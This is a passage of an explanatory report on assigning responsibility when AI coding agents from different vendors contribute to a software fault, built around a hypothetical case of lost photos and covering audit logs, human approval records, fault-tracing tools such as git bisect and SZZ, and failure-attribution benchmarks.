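The protection therefore depends on somebody else holding a copy of the last hash. If the forger controls every copy, they can replace the whole chain. Public logs such as Sigstore's *Rekor* reduce this risk by letting outsiders check that nobody has removed or altered an entry. Purdue University runs a monitor that does this, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. But hashing cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody recorded.

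Git's history is itself a hash chain, because each commit's hash depends on the commits before it. One of the student teams that Pinto and colleagues studied still rewrote its history to make its specifications look older than the code. The researchers checked for such rewrites in GitHub's separate activity record, which lists each time someone forcibly replaces a branch's history.

Chaining also takes little compute. Khan and K S built a chained log of 42,398 events from their 45 sessions. They altered one entry in the middle, and the check detected the change. Checking the whole log took about a third of a second.

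Hashes can also help identify true statements that may have become false because the code changed. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) attaches each of an agent's claims to a hash of the code it covers and everything that code depends on, and treats the claim as out of date if any of this changes. Vendor B's agent could have recorded its claim "this guard is redundant" in this way. If the hash had covered the comparison library, the claim would have been marked out of date after the bot's upgrade, before the employee saw the pull request.

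### When work crosses vendors

Vendor B's agent found the deletion routine in a pull request, perhaps days later, rather than receiving it directly from Vendor A's agent. To connect the two sessions, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both vendors' records.

| Identifier | What happens to it at a handoff |
|---|---|
| Vendor's session number | It stays in that vendor's logs unless the vendor also writes it somewhere shared. |
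| Trace number | It carries over if one agent's software calls the other's and both support it. |
| Pull request number | Both agents can record it, but it applies to only one platform. |
| Commit hash | Both agents can record it, but a squash merge creates a commit with a new one. |
| Hash of a file's contents | It is the same on every system until somebody edits the file. |

Matching sessions by time is much less reliable. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which the later session read a file last changed by the earlier one. The later session started within ten minutes of the earlier one's end in only six pairs. The median time between the change and the read was 8.8 days.

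Records of related work share a trace number, even if several programs did the work. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, calls each operation a span. Its draft rules for agents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, cover creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and using a tool. They include fields for the agent's ID, name and version. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that these fields identify the software but not who authorised it to act or within what limits.

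The rules still have "Development" status, so they may change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. One change renamed the field for the model's provider, so two vendors using different versions could record the same fact under different names. In the photo case, even using the same version wouldn't link the two agents automatically, because neither called the other.

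The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agents' security and identity. NIST was still consulting in spring 2026, asking for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. Its meetings on obstacles to adoption, starting in April, were for finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST had promised guidelines but had not yet set out a common record for handoffs between vendors.

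### Documents

Documents usually have weaker records than code. Suppose agents from two vendors also wrote the photo company's help page about deleting duplicates. An online editor such as Google Docs attributes edits to accounts in its version history, so an agent using an employee's account appears as the employee. Microsoft Word's tracked changes label each insertion and deletion with a name and time, but the name comes from the user's settings, and the label disappears when someone accepts the change.

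Content Credentials offer stronger evidence for images, videos and some documents, including PDFs. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that supports the standard adds a signed statement of how someone made or edited the file, along with a hash of the contents. The signature and hash can prove who signed the statement and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. A screenshot of the file doesn't include the statement, and some programs discard it when they save a copy.

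None of these records reliably survives copying and pasting. Version history and Content Credentials stay with the original file. Word can carry tracked changes into another document under some settings, but otherwise the pasted text looks like the work of whoever pasted it. The same happens when someone pastes code into a new file and commits it. A company that needs to know who wrote each paragraph could keep its documents in Git and have each agent commit its own edits.

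### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The examples don't include deleting duplicate photos or writing ordinary software. If a coding agent helped build a system for sorting job applications, the logging duty would apply to how that system operates. Its logs might show how it ranked an applicant, but not which agent wrote the ranking code.

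These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

### How much to log

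The argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. Storage is a fairly weak objection, since the 45 sessions that Khan and K S studied covered more than five months of one developer's work and came to only 76 megabytes. Bhave and colleagues found, however, that raw logs accumulate quickly when developers keep them alongside the code. They suggest keeping recent logs in full and simplifying older ones, but that could remove details an investigator needs if a fault stays hidden for a year.

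Privacy is a more serious objection. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions, partly because the agent repeated secrets in its messages and commands. Their chained log contained no such text because it left out all prompts, messages, commands and file contents. A log like that could show that Vendor B's agent edited the file, but not why it did so. Full logs can also contain customers' personal data, and they let an employer see everything an employee asked an agent.

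Vendors are reluctant to share logs that contain trade secrets. Vendor B's log, for example, might reveal to Vendor A how B instructs its agent. A reasonable compromise is for each vendor to keep its own full log and give the customer a hash of it when the session ends. If there is a dispute, the vendor can show the log to an investigator, who checks it against the hash. The customer would also need the vendor's promise to keep the log, because a deleted log can't be recovered from its hash.

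### The record an investigator would need

For the lost photos, an investigator would need the following:

1. The three original commits, each signed by the agent or bot that made it, and a record linking them to the squashed commit.
2. The raw log of Vendor B's session, including its instructions and the version of the library that the agent checked before removing the guard.
3. The bot's settings, the library's old and new version numbers, and the name of whoever allowed the bot to change this branch.
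4. The exact version of the code that the employee approved, with its test results and the time of approval.
5. A build attestation linking the released program to the squashed commit.
6. The program's own log of which photos it deleted and what the library had reported about each one.

The second item would probably be the hardest to get, because Vendor B may hold the only copy and has an obvious interest in what it shows. The photo company could save the other five itself, ideally on the day of the release.

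## What a human approval shows

In many software teams, whoever approves or merges a change answers for it. The Linux kernel applies a strict version of this rule to AI-generated code, making the human who submits it take full responsibility. Practitioners surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) repeatedly said that people would still have to oversee AI-generated code, and some gave legal exposure as a reason.

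Under this rule, the photo company's employee is responsible for the lost photos. That seems fair if the employee understood the change, or at least had a reasonable chance to, but the approval is weak evidence of either. It shows that somebody with the authority pressed a button, and the record is the same whether the employee spent an hour reading the code or ten seconds looking at the test results.

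Farrag and Saber cite a study from before agents, in which only 14 per cent of 570 code review comments at Microsoft were about defects. They also cite evidence that review helps when reviewers participate. In three open-source projects, components had more defects after release if reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes.

### Compulsory checks and human checks

Farrag and Saber examined what vendors' own documents reveal about approvals. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. These covered four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls on pull requests, and the terms of seven providers. For each of the nine events from task assignment to deployment, they looked for five things:

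- **Authority:** who may act.
- **Execution:** who acted, and under whose name.
- **Verification:** who must check the work, and whether anything forces them to.
- **Consequence:** whether the terms make the provider or the user responsible. The terms don't go into single events, so this has one answer per provider.
- **Record:** what evidence of the event remains.

Verification was first placed on a single scale, from enforced through advised to absent. Cursor's approving agent didn't fit that scale, because the check is compulsory but no person performs it. Two separate questions replaced the scale: does the software refuse to proceed until the check happens, and does a person do the checking?

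| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work stops until the check happens** | An approval that the repository's settings require | Tests that must pass before a merge; Cursor's approving agent |
| **Work can continue without it** | Advice in the documentation to review changes before merging | Review agents that only comment, such as Cursor's Bugbot |

The photo company's employee had to approve the pull request only if the company had turned on required approvals. Farrag and Saber infer that this setting is off by default, because GitHub's documentation explains how to enable it. They list 15 mechanisms that make a check compulsory, and customers can turn off, leave off or sometimes bypass 13 of them.

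Even when human approval is compulsory, a person can give it without reviewing the work. By default, automated workflows don't run on a Copilot pull request until a person clicks a button to allow them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to inspect the changes first, but the button works whether or not they have.

The study's main finding is that none of the documents describes a record that would show a user had checked an agent's output, even though several providers' terms make users responsible for checking it. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but its listed fields don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or what they examined. Where approvals are optional, someone could read every line and merge without submitting a review, leaving no record of the reading.

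An approval may also apply to an earlier version of the code than the one merged. GitHub's auto-merge feature automatically merges a pull request once its tests pass. If an account with write access adds a commit in the meantime, auto-merge stays on. Optional settings can cancel the old approval or require a new one from someone other than the last contributor, but Farrag and Saber infer that both are off by default. If the photo company's employee had approved the pull request before the bot upgraded the library, the company could have had a human approval for a combination of changes that no human had seen.

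These findings are about documents, and teams may keep better records than their vendors describe. Farrag and Saber don't present any dispute whose outcome depended on a missing approval record. Claims that something is absent are also easy to get wrong. Other readers overturned five of the study's first eight. The main finding is also a claim of absence, although further readings of the same pages didn't overturn it. An independent coder matched 23 of 25 decisions on the two questions, but many of the other classifications had only one reader.

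Farrag and Saber report that Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the merged requests, 15.4 per cent showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5 per cent showed no visible interaction, though somebody may still have read the code in the latter group.

### Agents that approve

Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that approves changes within a risk limit the customer sets. The agent can use findings from Cursor's review agents, and waits up to about eight minutes for them. If a review agent reports something that needs human review, the approving agent withholds approval. If a review agent skipped the latest commit, the approving agent decides without that agent's findings. Under a template from Cursor, the approving agent approves very low-risk changes, approves low-risk ones unless something is unclear, and sends medium-risk ones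 to people. Cursor cautions that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

A new routine that deletes users' files ought to score as risky. But if the routine was already in use without its guard, and the library upgrade arrived later in its own pull request, the upgrade would look like the kind of minor update these agents are meant to approve. The photo company could prevent this with a policy file requiring human review of anything that affects deletion, though someone would still have to realise that an image-comparison library does. Such files override the risk limit, and a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it.

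Other vendors sell similar products. cubic's *Auto-approval* describes a feature that can submit the GitHub approval for low-risk changes in which cubic's agent found no issues. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a trial version that approves only pull requests that Greptile's review scored five out of five.

For years, bots have merged changes that no person read, usually under a fixed rule such as "merge minor updates if the tests pass". Farrag and Saber argue that Cursor's agent is new because it judges the particular change and then issues an approval that the documented records don't distinguish from a person's. GitHub's audit log has a field for agents, but it may not help. A Cursor automation initially runs with the credentials of the person who configured it, and none of the archived pages shows whether GitHub would mark its actions as an agent's. An investigator who finds an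 approval under an employee's name may therefore need to ask whether the employee gave it.

GitHub has kept the writing and approving of agents' work further apart. Its cloud agent can't approve its own pull requests. Where a repository requires approvals, the person who asked for the work can't supply one either, according to GitHub, so a second person must review it. Without this rule, an employee could add code to the product alone by having an agent write it and then approving it. Where approvals are optional, the person who asked for the work can merge it without a second reviewer. Farrag and Saber also found a feature in the Copilot app that lets a user tell an agent to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and then merge it.

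On 1 September, GitHub announced that administrators can let a different Copilot product, its review agent, give approvals that count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. GitHub did not specify in the September announcement whether the review agent's approval would count on the cloud agent's work. If it does, agents from a single vendor could write a change and satisfy a one-approval rule.

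### When changes outnumber reviewers

An approver may also have too little time to understand each change. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, separate two things that people expect an approver to have. Authority is the formal right to make a decision that takes effect. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what a change does and how it could fail, well enough to answer for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code, so even an expert can lack it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both:

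*vacuum(D) = D occurred, and no one had both authority over D and capacity for D*

Matthias's responsibility gap comes from a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, whereas a responsibility vacuum can involve ordinary code that the approver would have understood with another half-hour to review it.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare two rates. *G* is the number of changes that need approval in a given period, and *H* is the number that a person can properly understand in that period. Review works while *G* is no greater than *H*. It can still work when *G* is slightly higher, up to a threshold of *τH*, where *τ* depends on the reviewer, the tools and the difficulty of the changes.

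Suppose the photo company's employee has four hours a day for reviews. A typical change takes 30 minutes to understand, so *H* is 8 changes a day. Even when rushed, the employee needs at least 20 minutes to understand a change. The threshold is therefore 12 changes a day, and *τ* is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5.

| Changes a day (*G*) | *G* ÷ *H* | Minutes for each | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 40 | Understand every change |
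| 12 | 1.5 | 20 | Barely understand every change |
| 40 | 5 | 6 | Look at the test results and approve |

At 40 changes a day, the employee still has authority over every change but lacks the capacity to review any of them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They say the transition happens suddenly, at a threshold beyond which review no longer works as a basis for decisions.

That conclusion assumes that the employee divides the day evenly. The employee could instead spend 30 minutes on each of the eight riskiest changes and approve the other 32 on their test results. Those eight would get a proper review, and the vacuum would cover only the rest. But the employee would need to choose the right eight, which is hard when the dangerous change removes a guard that appears redundant.

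The argument also assumes a fixed number of reviewers. Five people with four hours each could handle all 40 changes. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that agents can always produce more, since *G* has no natural limit. That is true, but it doesn't show how many companies have passed the threshold, and their paper contains no data.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a gain of roughly 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across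 all developers at the same time, so it could have had other causes.

The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. In the example above, that would take the photo company's employee from 6 changes a day to 12. Review changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
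| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before. One would expect this if *H* is limited and *G* rises. But a silent approval can follow careful reading, so these figures don't show how many changes people understood. Reviewers didn't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with similar changes by the same developer, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to a decision.

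He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and reverts did not make up a larger share of the work of developers who adopted AI. Bug fixes also did not clearly increase in the two weeks after AI-written changes. These findings are evidence against the fear that less thorough human review quickly leads to bad code.

This evidence is weaker for faults that take longer to appear. The photo company's routine would pass these tests until someone looked for an old photo. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that a growing number of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts. The company they studied had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so its experience may be better than most.

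### Can more automated checks make things worse?

Companies often respond to a failure by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this widens the responsibility vacuum when reviewers are already overloaded. Reading a green tick is faster than reading code, so reviewers read less code as they see more ticks, and over time the team stops treating the code as the main thing to review. *H* then falls even though reviewers have as many hours as before.

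At He and colleagues' company, written human comments became rarer as automated review spread, which fits this account. But the number of pull requests was also rising, and that alone could explain why people commented on a smaller share of them.

Automated checks can also increase *H*. If the photo company's employee spends 10 of the 30 minutes building the program and running tests, automating that work leaves 20 minutes per change, and *H* rises from 8 to 12 a day. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better automated signals may move the threshold, so whether a particular check helps or hurts has to be tested. An AI reviewer can have either effect. Some respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* described having to "review the AI review", which takes time the AI was supposed to save.

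The meaning of "worse" also matters, because Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with whether anyone can answer for a decision, not whether it does harm. An automated test that used an unreadable file would have saved the photos, and the users would surely have preferred that, even if the test had also encouraged the employee to read less code. Their argument is most convincing for checks that reassure reviewers without testing anything new, such as a second AI reviewer that also assumes the old version of the library, and much less convincing for a test that catches a specific failure.

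Reviewers might also feel less responsible when an AI system has already checked the work. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described feeling accountable to the team when colleagues reviewed their code. They still felt accountable when a language model reviewed it, but to their own professional standards. These accounts come from people whose code was under review, not from reviewers, and feeling responsible isn't the same as reading carefully. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports eye-tracking evidence that people pay less visual attention to AI-generated code, which may mean that they trust it too much.

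Neither result isolates how an AI check affects the person who approves a change. An experiment could do so by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty change, telling only one group that an AI reviewer had passed it, and comparing how many people in each group found the fault and how responsible they felt. An approver could feel less pressure from coworkers while outsiders expect more, since participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' bank experiments held humans with AI teammates more responsible.

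### One approver, or an owner for the whole system?

There are good reasons to keep one named approver. The users who lost photos, or an investigator acting for them, could ask a particular person what happened. That person also knows they have the power to refuse. When several people share an approval, each may assume that another has read the code. A named approver works best when *G* is low enough for that person to review the changes properly. With 40 changes a day, the approver becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the company's decision to work that fast.

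Romanchuk and Bondar identify three options for a company. It can slow down until people can understand every change, which gives up much of the benefit of using agents. It can make somebody responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system. Or it can let automated systems decide and accept liability as an organisation. No individual would then be responsible for single decisions, and this option would need legal rules that are still largely undeveloped.

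The second option would suit the photo company. The owner of its deletion system would decide which bots may change the code, which tests must pass and how many changes each reviewer gets. The owner couldn't understand every change either, but could reasonably understand these controls. Better controls would have prevented the loss. This is close to Thompson's proposal that organisations name particular people to watch over their structure. If the company gave the job to a team without naming anyone, it would recreate the problem of many hands.

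A company could have both a system owner and named approvers. It could keep human approval for changes that might destroy data, give approvers enough time to review them, and make the owner answer for everything that merges without approval. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and monitor the code that people no longer read.

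Approvers could also write a sentence about what they checked. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that people who have to write such records may produce evidence of compliance rather than judgement. A specific sentence is still more useful than a click. If the employee had written "the guard is redundant because the library raises an error on unreadable files", an investigator could find that this was true of the old version of the library and false of the new one. The employee would have to explain why they hadn't checked the new version, and the system's owner would have to explain why a bot could install it without a test for unreadable files.

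## Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

Even if the photo company knows who made each change, it still has to find the change that destroyed the photos. Developers usually trace a bug to a commit by testing old versions of the program with git bisect, looking up who last changed a line with git blame, or working back from the fix with the SZZ algorithm. These methods can identify different commits in the photo company's code.

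### Testing old versions

A developer who uses git bisect needs a version that has the bug, an earlier version that doesn't, and a test that tells them apart. Git then runs a binary search:

1. Git loads a version about halfway between the good version and the bad one.
2. The developer tests it and marks it good or bad.
3. If it is bad, the bug arrived in that version or earlier. If it is good, the bug arrived later. Either way, about half of the remaining versions drop out.
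4. The search repeats until Git can report the first bad commit.

Testers can find the change that caused a fault quickly by testing the middle version in the range, ruling out half of the versions, and repeating this on the rest. In an example from the Git manual, about 10 tests are enough to search 675 versions. A script can run the tests automatically.

For the photo company, a suitable test would give the routine two different photos in the unreadable format and check that both survive. On the original branch, Vendor A's commit passes because the guard is there, and Vendor B's passes because the old library still raises an error. The version with the upgrade fails, so bisect reports the dependency bot's commit.

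That answer is correct but incomplete, because bisect finds only the last change needed for the failure. If the bot had upgraded the library before Vendor B's agent removed the guard, bisect would have reported the removal instead.

The investigator also needs to test each version with the library that the project used at that point. If the investigator uses the new library for every test, Vendor B's commit fails and bisect reports the removal. Two honest experts could therefore run the same search on the same branch and identify different parties.

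### Looking up who last changed a line

git blame prints a file with the commit that last changed each line. Git's manual warns that the output reveals nothing about lines that somebody has deleted or replaced.

On the branch, blame attributes the line that deletes photos to Vendor A and the library's new version number to the bot. It attributes no line to Vendor B, because Vendor B's agent only removed code. An investigator would naturally start from the line that deleted the photos and arrive at Vendor A, whose commit would have been safe with either version of the library.

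Git can also find deletions with `git log -S`, which searches for commits that added or removed a particular piece of text. A search for the guard would find both Vendor A's commit and Vendor B's, but the investigator would have to suspect that a guard was missing and know some of its wording.

### Working back from a fix

Researchers use the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005, to study large numbers of bugs. It starts with the commit that fixed a bug, lists the lines that the fix deleted or changed, and runs git blame on those lines in the version just before the fix. It then marks the commits that last changed those lines as suspected causes of the bug.

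This assumes that the lines a fix replaces are the ones that introduced the bug. The photo company could fix its routine in several ways, and SZZ would report something different for each:

| Fix | What SZZ reports |
|---|---|
| Put the guard back | Nothing, because the fix only adds lines |
| Return to the old library | The bot's upgrade |
| Rewrite the deletion line to move photos to a recoverable folder | Vendor A's commit |

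Whoever writes the fix can therefore influence the answer, even by accident. The photo company, which has an interest in the outcome, would presumably write the fix.

### How often SZZ is right

Researchers measure SZZ's accuracy on bugs whose cause developers have traced to a specific commit. They usually report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) tested SZZ and its successors on several datasets, including 200 fixes to the Linux kernel. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested ten variants of SZZ and Claude Code on 79 bugs in Java projects.

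| Method | F1, Linux | F1, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| R-SZZ, which keeps only the most recent suspect | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LLM4SZZ, in which a language model assesses the suspects | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent, in which an agent searches the history of every file the fix changed | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Claude Code, with the whole repository and no set method | not tested | 0.77 |

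The two columns aren't directly comparable because Risse and Böhme averaged the scores of individual fixes, while Kondo and colleagues pooled all the reported commits. Pooling heavily penalises a method that lists many suspect commits. In the Java test, the original SZZ reported 186 commits, of which 52 were correct.

Agents probably do better because they can search more widely. When Risse and Böhme gave LLM4SZZ newer models, its score hardly changed. Their own agent took short phrases from the fix and searched old commits for them, which works even when a fix only adds lines. If the photo company restored the guard, an agent could search for the guard's text and find the commit that removed it.

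Accuracy can be much lower for security flaws. On one set of Java flaws in *MAS-SZZ* (2026), the original SZZ had an F1 of 0.13 and the best method had 0.38.

### Bugs that need two changes

Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 bugs on which Claude Code disagreed with the dataset in at least one run. Claude Code was wrong about six and the dataset was wrong about seven. The other nine had ambiguous or incomplete answers. In four of the nine, one commit introduced a hidden weakness and a later commit triggered it by changing how the program used that code. For each of these four, the researchers confirmed that a test passed before the later commit, failed after it and passed again after the fix.

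The loss of the photos follows the same pattern, since removing the guard created a weakness and the upgrade triggered it. In such cases, there is no single correct answer to which commit introduced the bug.

Kondo and colleagues then corrected four of the dataset's labels and left out 12 bugs, including all nine ambiguous ones. Claude Code's F1 on the remaining 67 was 0.938. That is impressive for bugs clearly caused by one change, but it is little evidence of how well Claude Code would trace faults like the photo company's, which the corrected dataset excludes.

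### Squash merges, reformatting and mixed commits

The answers above all depend on the three original commits. In the main version, bisect and blame can lead only to the squashed commit, which lists Vendor A's agent as its author, and a `git log -S` search for the guard finds nothing. An ordinary merge keeps the original commits, although bisect's `--first-parent` option identifies only the whole merge as the source of the fault.

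Reformatting can make blame and SZZ identify the wrong commit, but it doesn't affect bisect, because it changes lines without changing what the program does. The manual for Chromium's *git hyper blame* shows a file in which blame attributes almost every line to a formatting change. Developers can tell Git to skip such commits, but an investigator should check the list, because Git treats each skipped commit "as if the change never happened", and somebody might have added one that did more than reformat.

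Commits that mix unrelated changes cause a different problem. If Vendor B's agent had removed the guard in the same commit that renamed variables and fixed a typing error, bisect could identify the commit but not which change in it caused the fault. If a fix also includes unrelated changes, SZZ might trace those lines to commits that didn't cause the fault. A developer can skip versions that don't run, but if the faulty commit is next to a skipped version, Git can only narrow the search to a group of commits.

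### Tracing code to the instruction behind it

A commit may be too large a unit for tracing a fault, even when its author is clear. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) traced smaller blocks of code in a 21,000-line program for which Claude wrote all the code. The program recovers data formats from Apple software. Its records consist of 210 commits and 25 sessions, in which the user gave 678 instructions.

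Leith's tool divides each function into blocks, starting a new one wherever the program can take a different path. It then uses `git log -L`, which lists the commits that changed a given range of lines, to find each block's origin and later edits. Git often loses track of a block when somebody moves part of a file into a new file. In that case the tool searches the older file for the block's text, and then for the name of the function around it. If it still can't identify the origin, it reports the block as unresolved. Adding the search by function name cut the unresolved share from 11.4 to 0.4 per cent, although the paper elsewhere gives the remaining share as 1.9 per cent.

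Leith found the command in the session log that made each block's commit, then examined the instructions and actions that led to it to explain why the block exists. About 90 per cent of the 1,848 blocks came from planned work rather than from a response to a bug or failed test. Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the commits separately and agreed on that figure, but not always on the details. For example, Codex attributed 38 per cent of blocks to planned analysis of compiled files, while Claude attributed 27 per cent. The trace from a block to its session is therefore firmer evidence than a model's opinion about why the agent wrote the block.

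Session logs also record mistakes that never reach Git. Claude wrote code 105 times, and in 15 of those cases tests caught an error before the commit. Four of these errors were in the program, eight were in new tests, and three were failures to update existing tests or scripts after a correct change. Some logs were missing because Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, and Leith noticed this too late.

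The same method would help the photo company only if Vendor B had kept its session log. Block tracing also starts from code that still exists, so it would not lead to the deleted guard. And Leith studied one project that used one vendor's agent, so nobody had to match records from different companies.

### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Automated failure attribution uses the log of a failed run to identify the agent and step responsible. Most research on it concerns agents that work together in one system. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems that tried to answer questions requiring research on the web or in files.

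A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For agent *i* acting at step *t*:

*decisive(i, t) = 1 if the run failed but would succeed with step t corrected, and 0 otherwise*

If several errors qualify, the benchmark counts only the earliest. Agent-level accuracy is the share of logs for which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies the exact step.

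If the photo company's commits are treated as steps, the result depends heavily on the "earliest" rule. Correcting either the guard's removal or the upgrade would have saved the photos, so the rule selects the earlier change, Vendor B's removal of the guard. Git blame led to Vendor A and git bisect to the bot. One could argue that removing the guard was not a mistake when Vendor B's agent did it, in which case the rule would select the upgrade.

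Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the results, in per cent, when GPT-4o didn't have the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
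|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

The best agent-level accuracy was 53.5 per cent and the best step-level accuracy was 14.2 per cent, averaged over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer provided. In short logs, all three methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, which makes agent-level accuracy easier to achieve.

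People found the task hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But scores from 2026 need careful reading, because researchers have changed the test as well as the methods. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answer and removes data that would reveal where somebody inserted an error. *DeFA* (2026) also counts predictions within one or three steps of the error. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a stricter measure that requires both the agent and the exact step to be right. The same method could look good or bad depending on which test or measure an article reports.

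The largest successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This gives more reliable labels than asking experts to judge a log, but it favours failures with a single cause. The creators would have discarded a run with only the guard's removal or only the library upgrade, because neither alone would have lost any photos.

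*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled runs that allows for more than one reasonable attribution. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because no agent had caused the failure. A method that must always name an agent would be wrong about all 12.

### Changing one step and running it again

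An investigator can test a suspected cause directly by replaying the run. They restore everything as it was just before the suspected step, change only that step, and let the run continue. If the failure disappears, the step probably mattered. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on such replays to find errors in logs.

Replay is reliable for ordinary software. The photo company could run its deletion routine on the same photos, once with the guard restored and once with the old library, and each test would give the same result if repeated. The tests would show whether each change was necessary for the loss, and they require no AI model.

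Replaying an agent's decision is much harder. An investigator might ask whether Vendor B's agent would have kept the guard if its instructions had mentioned the coming upgrade. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun could differ by chance. Kondo and colleagues ran Claude Code three times on each of the 79 bugs, with no way to control its random choices, and all three runs gave the same answer for 68 of them. Setting a model to always choose the most likely word reduces the variation but may not remove it.

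The solution is to repeat both versions many times and compare how often they fail:

*effect of the step = failure rate with the original step − failure rate with the changed step*

Suppose Vendor B's agent removes the guard in 12 of 20 reruns with its original instructions, and in 3 of 20 when the instructions mention the upgrade. This drop of 45 percentage points, from 60 to 15 per cent, is good evidence that the missing information made the removal more likely. It doesn't prove that the agent would have kept the guard in the original run if the instructions had mentioned the upgrade, because the agent still removed it in 3 of the reruns that did.

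Updates are a bigger obstacle to a fair replay, which needs the original model, instructions and tool results. By the time of a dispute, Vendor B may have changed its agent's instructions, and the model developer may have withdrawn the model. If a newer model keeps the guard, that is weak evidence that the old one would have kept it. The customer can't preserve the original model without the developer's help.

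### Use as evidence in a dispute

The strongest evidence would be a test that any expert can repeat. For the lost photos, that means running the routine with and without the guard, on the old and new versions of the library. A bisect search can also be good evidence if the expert states which version of the library each test used. Git can save a log of the search for another expert to replay.

Results from blame, SZZ and AI investigators are better treated as leads. An investigator can confirm a lead by testing the program just before and after the suspected commit, as Kondo and colleagues did. Even then, the investigator can identify a vendor from the commit only if the commit's authorship record is accurate.

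Failure attribution from logs is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were more useful across many failures than for any single one. In the system with the long logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That helps a developer decide what to improve, but a vendor facing a claim for one loss could fairly object that the method is often wrong about single cases. The photo company's agents also had no shared log, so the methods might be less accurate there than on a benchmark like Who&When.

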